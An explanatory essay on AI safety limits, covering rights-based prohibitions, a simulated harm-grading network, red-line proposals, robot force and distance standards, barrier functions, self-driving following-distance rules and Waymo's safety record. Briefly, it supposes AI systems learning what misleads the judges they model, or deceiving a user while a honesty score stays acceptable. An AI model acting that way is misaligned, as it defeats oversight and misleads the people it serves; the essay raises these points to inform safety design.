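Law already has short lists of prohibitions and a way to apply them. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes that AI systems respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference. These include the rights to life, property and security of the person, and the right not to be tortured. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights, which entitle people to things such as education, because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide people with health care or a pension.

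They chose rights over human values in general mainly because countries are more likely to agree on rights. They cite a review of 84 published lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. People can agree to protect life for religious, ethical or political reasons without settling which reason is correct.

A phrase such as "the right to life" is too vague for a program to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define a behavior as compatible with human rights if a particular court or similar body would judge it compatible. The body would normally ask which rights are relevant, whether the behavior interferes with them, and whether the interference is legally justified. The AI would learn from past cases and other sources to predict the judgment, then discard plans that the body would probably reject.

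This puts human values into the running system through a model of judges. The model has to represent how judges weigh Alice's interests against other people's, even if it doesn't represent what she wants. Most rights can give way to others in some circumstances, though the right not to be tortured is a rare exception. Nobody can say in advance whether free speech or privacy should take priority, for example, so the court weighs both in each case. When judges decide whether doctors may disconnect a patient from life support, they may also draw on ethical theories and ordinary moral feeling. The meaning of even a short list of rights depends on thousands of decisions.

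Predicting court rulings has an advantage over learning everyone's values, because a court gives one authoritative answer that people can inspect and later overrule. But courts mostly judge things that have already happened, while the AI has to predict judgments about plans nobody has tried. A system that models judges accurately may also learn what misleads them, which is the danger Kumar and Garrabrant saw in human models.

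Bajgar and Horenovsky avoid paralysis by making the penalty for a violation large but finite. If the penalty is equivalent to a $10 million loss for the system's owner, a one-in-10,000 chance of a violation is equivalent to a $1,000 loss, so the system can take small risks, as people do when they drive. But the system could also justify a violation that was certain to occur if it earned $20 million. Bajgar and Horenovsky say that an AI should never be allowed to violate human rights in pursuit of its goals, and a finite penalty alone can't guarantee that.

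Negative rights also permit a robot to walk past Alice while she drowns. They might allow it to mislead her too, unless lawmakers add a new right. Russell has suggested a right to mental security, which would include the right not to be lied to by AI systems.

### A three-item vocabulary of harm

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tests how little information about people an AI system can manage with. The title refers to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In Balogh's small simulated world, people get thirsty and ask a neural network for water, which may be poisoned. The network has two steps to serve each request, but it can instead ignore the request and earn a reward for a task of its own.

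Balogh first proves that some human content is necessary. If neither the network's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the recipient, the network learns exactly the same behavior however harm is labeled.

He then adds a fixed vocabulary of harm. Poisoning anyone gets a grade of 0, failing to serve a request in time gets 0.2, and an event without harm gets 1. Each action receives the lowest grade the network would have to accept if it took that action, then made the best choices it could while events went as badly as possible. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

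| Action | Grade for the immediate effect | Grade with later effects included |
|---|---|---|
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |
| Serve the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |

The network's own task does no immediate harm, but doing it first would leave too little time to both replace the water and serve it. The network may take only actions with a grade of at least 0.5, so it replaces the water. Among the allowed actions, it chooses the one that earns it the most reward. Multiplying its reward by the grade would be a weaker safeguard. If its own task were worth 20 points and helping were worth 3, the task, with a grade of 0.2, would score 20 × 0.2 = 4, which is still more than helping would score.

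The networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, but their world is tiny, and 27 roles describe every relevant combination of need, water, time and action. The vocabulary also contains more than prohibitions, because it treats a failure to help as harm. If Balogh had included only poisoning, the network could have left everyone thirsty.

His rule also answers one of D'Alessandro's objections. When no action reaches 0.5, the network must take one with the highest grade, so it has a basis for choosing between bad options. But the calculation assumes the worst about events. In a real house, almost any action could conceivably kill someone, so every action could get a grade of 0. The rule would then permit every action, because they would all tie for the highest grade.

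### What happened to the proposals

Dalrymple pursued his broader approach through Safeguarded AI, a program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that, because of rapid progress in frontier AI, the program would stop investing in specialized AI systems that used its mathematical tools and would broaden the tools instead. ARIA cancelled the part of the program meant to develop a general workflow for safeguarded AI. The program now aims to show the value of its tools in cybersecurity. In 2026, ARIA reported that Dalrymple had handed leadership of the program to Nora Ammann.

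This change doesn't refute deontic sufficiency, because ARIA didn't report a failed attempt to specify existential safety. But success in cybersecurity would be limited evidence for the hypothesis, because a rule that a program must never reveal a password is much easier to specify than a rule that a plan must never endanger humanity.

Supporters of red lines disagreed about definitions. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss unacceptable AI risks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes seven areas of concern, from loss of control to human rights, and notes that the specific proposals didn't have full consensus.

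The proposals varied in how much they relied on human values. One would ban systems that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's behavior) while they run. A program could check for such updates without knowing what anyone values. But participants pointed out that AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary. Another would bar the release of a system that shifts beliefs on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy. Participants couldn't easily say what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that an AI had caused a psychological harm.

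### If the machine already knows what people value

A short list of prohibitions is most attractive when knowledge of human values is scarce, and a reader commenting on *Safety First* argues that it no longer is. Powerful AI will almost certainly contain a language model, and language models are trained on enormous amounts of text about what makes people happy or unhappy. If people can control such a system well enough to stop it from killing everyone, they can presumably also make it check with them before doing anything its language model rates as a bad idea. The commenter concedes that this check would probably fail if the system searched hard for plans that its language model wrongly rated as good.

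Another comment compares the short list to a zoo manual for keeping orangutans alive, which might run to a few hundred pages. A language model can absorb far more than that, so brevity matters mainly to people who want to check plans with mathematical software that can't handle so much information. This seems right, and it means the main advantage of short lists is now that people can inspect and verify them, rather than that machines can't learn anything richer.

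Dalrymple himself now argues, in *Dialogue*, an online debate with Gabriel Alfour, that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. Alfour replies that neither people nor language models have discovered what it means to be good. He argues that human morality works best close to everyday experience and fails badly outside it. He asks, for example, what an entity with power over everyone else should do. Dalrymple concedes that most people haven't grasped goodness, and doesn't claim to have fully grasped it himself.

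If Alfour is right, a language model's moral judgment will be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where a powerful machine could do the most damage. A rule against seizing control of a country's water supply would still be useful in those situations, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it and included it in the list.

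## Are the safety limits of robots and self-driving cars free of value judgments?

Engineers have spent decades anticipating how industrial robots and cars injure people, and they have turned much of what they learned into safety envelopes, which are physical limits, such as speed, force or distance, that a machine must stay within. A factory robot that hands Alice car parts has no information about what she wants. It stays within its limits, and a technician can check this with a force gauge. This is probably the best working example of safety without a model of preferences, so it matters who chose the limits and how.

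### How hard a robot may press

Collaborative robots share a workspace with people and may touch them, unlike traditional industrial robots, which work behind fences. In 2016 the standards organization ISO published a technical specification for them, ISO/TS 15066. One of its key ideas, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, is that accidental contact between a robot and a person must not cause pain or injury.

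The specification limits both force and pressure. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that force limits usually matter when a large surface touches a person, and pressure limits when an edge does. If a robot pushes on Alice's arm with 100 newtons, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimeter through a pad of 10 square centimeters, but 500 through a metal edge of 0.2 square centimeters. The limits also depend on whether the robot clamps a body part or only knocks it aside. For a clamped hand, the specification allows 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object.

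The pressure limits come from experiments on people. Researchers at the University of Mainz studied 29 points on the body for DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how they pressed on each point with a test jig. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) reports that 100 volunteers pressed a button when they reached their pain threshold. The researchers measured pain because nobody had accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, and experiments to get it face practical obstacles.

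People start to feel pain at very different pressures, so the experiment produced a range of thresholds. DGUV says only that specific values were selected from this distribution for use in standards. Suppose the thresholds of 100 volunteers at one point on the body are 101, 102, 103 and so on up to 200 newtons per square centimeter. At a limit of 110, ten of them would feel pain, and at 150, half would. The measurements can't determine which limit is right, so someone has to decide how many people may feel pain and weigh that against how slow and weak a robot can be before it is useless.

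Many of the other limits had less evidence behind them. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* says most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were preliminary because they relied on unverified data from a literature survey. In later tests summarized by DGUV (2019), researchers slowly increased clamping and impact loads until volunteers felt slight pain. Slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) say the rules allowed no impact to the head or neck.

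ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to OEM Magazine, the revision took nearly eight years and brought the requirements for collaborative robots into the standard. Engineers have to assess the whole application, not just the arm, because a robot that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a screwdriver. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes tests of the robot, tool and workpiece together.

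Human values enter these limits when people decide to use pain as the standard and choose a number from the range. The robot needs no further information about values while it operates. The limits permit harms that don't involve pressing on anyone, such as filming Alice while she changes her shoes. They also forbid some welcome contact, such as a firm massage, even if Alice asked for one and knew it would hurt a little.

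### How close a robot may come

A robot can also avoid touching anyone by slowing down or stopping as a person approaches. ISO/TS 15066 calls this speed and separation monitoring. The robot must keep at least a distance of

*S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z*

from the person. *S_h* is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, *S_r* is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S_s* is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for a hand that reaches into the area before the sensors detect it, and *Z* for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

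If no sensor measures the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 meters per second, a brisk walk. Suppose the robot moves toward Alice at 1 meter per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.4 seconds to stop. Alice can cover 0.8 meters in that time, and the robot covers 0.1 meters before it brakes and 0.2 meters while braking. With another 0.3 meters for *C* and *Z* together, the robot and Alice must stay 1.4 meters apart. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes at the same rate, it stops sooner, and 0.88 meters is enough.

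This rule depends on how fast people move, though not on what they want. If someone runs toward the faster robot at 4 meters per second, the safe distance is 2.6 meters. Designers who assume a speed of 1.6 meters per second have judged that people seldom run at robots in a factory. That is reasonable for trained workers, but not for a robot in a house with small children.

### Keeping a machine inside a safe set

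Control theorists have a general method for enforcing limits like these. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as staying within a "safe set" of states. Designers describe the set with a function *h(x)* that is zero or more when the state *x* is safe and negative when it isn't. For a robot that must stay at least half a meter from Alice, *h* could be its distance from her in meters, minus 0.5.

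*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a simple version of the condition for a system that moves in steps. At every step, the controller must choose an action that satisfies

*h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) · h(x_t)*,

where *η* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot is 1.5 meters from Alice, so *h* is 1, and *η* is 0.2. After one step *h* must be at least 0.8, after two at least 0.64, and after three at least 0.512. The robot can keep approaching, but it has to slow down as it nears the limit. In general *h* after *t* steps is at least *(1 − η)ᵗ* times its starting value, which is never negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

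Designers can add this condition to almost any controller. A planner, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, proposes a movement. If the movement would violate the condition, a small program substitutes the closest movement that wouldn't. The guarantee holds only if such a movement always exists. There isn't one if Alice runs at the robot faster than it can back away, so designers again have to assume something about how fast people move. The robot must also know where she is. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) is about making the method robust when a system doesn't know its state exactly.

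The theory doesn't determine which set is safe. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) takes "a closed set" as given and works out when a system will stay inside it. The method enforces a bad choice of set as reliably as a good one. If a programmer reverses the sign and defines *h* as 0.5 minus the distance, the same mathematics will keep the robot *within* half a meter of Alice wherever she goes. All of the value judgments are made in choosing the safe set.

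### How far behind should a car drive?

A car can't keep everyone at a fixed distance, because it has to share the road. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who all worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't prevent the cars around it from hitting it, and a rule against being there would keep it from driving at all. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident.

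The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The rear car needs a gap large enough for the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up. If the formula gives a positive number, the smallest safe gap is

*d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)*,

and otherwise it is zero. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*. *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

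Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car reaches 21 meters per second before it starts to brake.

| Distance in meters | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car travels before braking | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Rear car travels while braking | 55.1 | 36.75 |
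| Front car travels while braking | 25 | 25 |
| Gap needed | 40.4 | 22.0 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never hits the car in front if it starts with a safe gap and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem-proving program to check that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. This guarantee holds as long as the car brakes at the rate its designers assumed.

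But the two gaps affect people differently. If each car is 5 meters long, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour with the larger gap and about 2,700 with the smaller one. The smaller gap relies on harder braking, which throws passengers forward and gives the driver behind less time to react. The formula doesn't determine how much discomfort is acceptable in exchange for carrying more cars.

The safe gap also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops 5 meters sooner, and a rear car that left the 22-meter gap hits it at about 7.7 meters per second, or 17 miles per hour. Designers could make the model safer by assuming that the front car might stop instantly. The gaps would then grow to 65 and 47 meters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would not allow normal traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable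 values for these numbers.

Other rules in the model depend more obviously on how people see driving. One says that right-of-way is "given, not taken". Even the rule about rear-end collisions needs an exception for a front car that rolls backward down a hill, since most people would blame its driver. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a stricter rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed, but they reject it as overcautious for most societies because the car would block traffic. Impact measures have the same difficulty with good changes, and the designers of RSS resolve it by appealing to what other drivers expect.

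The following-distance rule prevents rear-end collisions very well, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. For example, a car could obey it while following Alice home to find out where she lives.

### Who decides what counts as careful?

Standards and laws contain several of the judgments that the formulas leave open.

| Source | What people decided beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
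| ISO/TS 15066 | How much pressure on the body is acceptable | Whether this person would mind |
| IEEE 2846 | Which assumptions about other road users a safety model must consider | The numbers |
| ISO 26262 | Which injuries belong to the same class of severity | How to grade a particular hazard |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | That the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | What such a driver would do |

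IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It doesn't set the numerical values for every road. It is reasonable to expect that a driver might brake hard, but probably not that they might suddenly reverse on a highway. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how often people do these things and partly on which risks everyone else should have to prepare for.

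ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers grade the harm a fault could cause on a scale from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the person may not survive, or death). They combine this grade with how often the situation arises and how easily people could prevent the harm to assign an integrity level. For a common situation that people can hardly control, S1 harm leads to level B, S2 to C and S3 to D, the most demanding. The classes are simple enough for engineers to use, but they ignore some differences people care about. One death and ten deaths are both S3, and a crash that injures nobody but destroys the only photographs of someone's grandmother is S0.

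A car can meet this standard and still drive badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a vehicle with flawless hardware and software can crash because it makes an unsafe decision. They propose a limit of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, compared with about one per million for human drivers, because they think society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. That is a judgment about public attitudes, and one could reasonably accept a car that was only ten times safer, since more people would die during the wait for a better one.

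The UK's standard is the most openly value-laden of these. No instrument can measure whether driving is "careful and competent". Courts have long used similar words to judge human drivers, case by case, and the act requires ministers to set out safety principles meant to achieve this level of safety. This standard is also higher than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or distracted by a phone.

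### Do the cars crash less?

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The most useful independent study is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organization. It compares about 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places from 2021 to 2024.

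During those years, companies had to report even minor scrapes involving self-driving cars to the government, while human drivers often didn't report their crashes. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, about 22% qualified, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving with no human supervision. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

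The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the study's figures for rear-end crashes, which the following-distance formula is meant to prevent. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second figure is reassuring because a car that avoids hitting others by braking abruptly could get hit from behind more often.

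*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crashes instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human-driven cars did both equally often. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from written descriptions, but found that its classifications reflected the framing of the companies that wrote them. Of 26 crashes in which contact-point data showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. The rear-end result is based on the contact data instead.

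Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over that distance, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It says no perfect comparison between human and driverless data exists. An earlier study of insurance claims had similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent cars with driver-assistance features.

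This is strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than the average person in the areas where it operates, without learning what each pedestrian values. It doesn't test RSS, which is another company's proposal. It also doesn't show that physical limits alone are enough, because Waymo's software also predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars therefore model people, but to anticipate their movements, not to decide what matters. The average driver is also an easier standard to beat than a careful and competent one.

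### A stopped school bus

One of Waymo's most persistent failures involved stopping for school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, and stay stopped. The rule exists because children may step into the road, but it applies even if the road looks empty. A car that creeps past a bus with nobody nearby can therefore keep a safe distance from everyone and still break the law.

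*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By November 17 it had updated all 3,067 affected cars with software that gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

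The cars misjudged what the bus driver was about to do, so a better model of people would have helped. But a fixed rule never to pass a school bus while its lights are flashing, whatever the driver seems to want, would have worked without one. The designers had included the right considerations in the system but hadn't made sure which one took priority. To set that priority, somebody has to judge that a child's safety matters more than a short delay.

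Fixing the priorities didn't end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car's query was the right one, but the person who answered it got a plain fact wrong.

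By late January, Austin's school district had recorded 23 such incidents and Atlanta's nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

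In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That may be true, although the raw totals don't prove it, because people drive far more miles there. But the UK's standard is a careful and competent driver, who would stop nearly every time, so under that standard this would be a weak defense.

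An accident in Santa Monica raises the same issue. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes the company as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, while an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. This comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver might already have been going slower, because it was drop-off time and parked cars can hide children. Regulators are examining how the car was meant to behave in such places. Designers could program a lower speed limit near schools at drop-off time, but they would first have to decide how much delay the extra caution is worth.

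### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Physical limits work well for factory robots, and fairly well for cars, because their designers know most of the hazards, can measure the injuries, and are designing for a narrow task. Standards bodies and regulators can then set the numerical limits. These conditions hold only partly for a general-purpose agent, which writes messages, handles files and spends money for many different users.

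| Condition | Factory robot | Self-driving car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers know the hazards | Mostly, after decades of accidents | Mostly, but new ones keep appearing | Only for particular tasks |
| People can measure the harm | Force and pressure | Crashes and injuries | Lost money, but hardly deception or humiliation |
| The task is narrow | Usually one work area | Driving in chosen areas | Whatever users ask for |
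| Someone can set common limits | ISO | Regulators and standards bodies | No comparable set of numbers |

Even for cars, the list of hazards was incomplete. According to an NHTSA notice, Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Another NHTSA notice describes a recall because cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo had no finished remedy in either case, so it first restricted where the cars could go by tightening weather limits and limiting freeway driving. It could do this because a taxi service can operate without using every road. The robot standard is narrow too. Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) excludes some uses, including law enforcement and the military.

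Part of this method applies directly to AI agents. If a language model controls a robot arm, engineers can still limit how hard the arm presses, because the limit doesn't depend on what chooses the movements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise say their definition of safety doesn't depend on how a car implements it. A barrier function could also keep an agent's spending below a fixed amount. These limits would prevent some serious accidents even if the agent badly misunderstood its user.

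Safety limits like these don't help much with harms that depend on meaning. To keep an agent from deceiving Alice, designers would need a function *h* that is negative for deceptive messages and zero or more for honest ones. No simple physical measurement, such as the number of words, would work. Designers could have a language model score each message for honesty and require a score of at least 0.8. The mathematics would then enforce that minimum, but the score would come from a model of what people believe and how they understand words. If that model were wrong, the agent could deceive Alice without leaving its "safe" set.

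Standards bodies would also have to work faster. The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, while developers now release new general-purpose models every few months. And people have to find out when a limit has failed. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded the violations, so the district could show that they continued after the recall. Other records for self-driving cars are still poor. IIHS says the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. An agent that sends Alice's medical records to the wrong person may leave no damage that anyone notices.

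The conditions are easier to meet when people give a general-purpose agent a narrow job. An agent that only reorders supplies for a hospital can buy too much, too little or the wrong thing, and the hospital can count each kind of error. Its managers could use past records to set limits on each order, much as engineers set a speed limit for a robot. They would still have to decide how much money they are willing to waste to reduce the chance of running out of blood.
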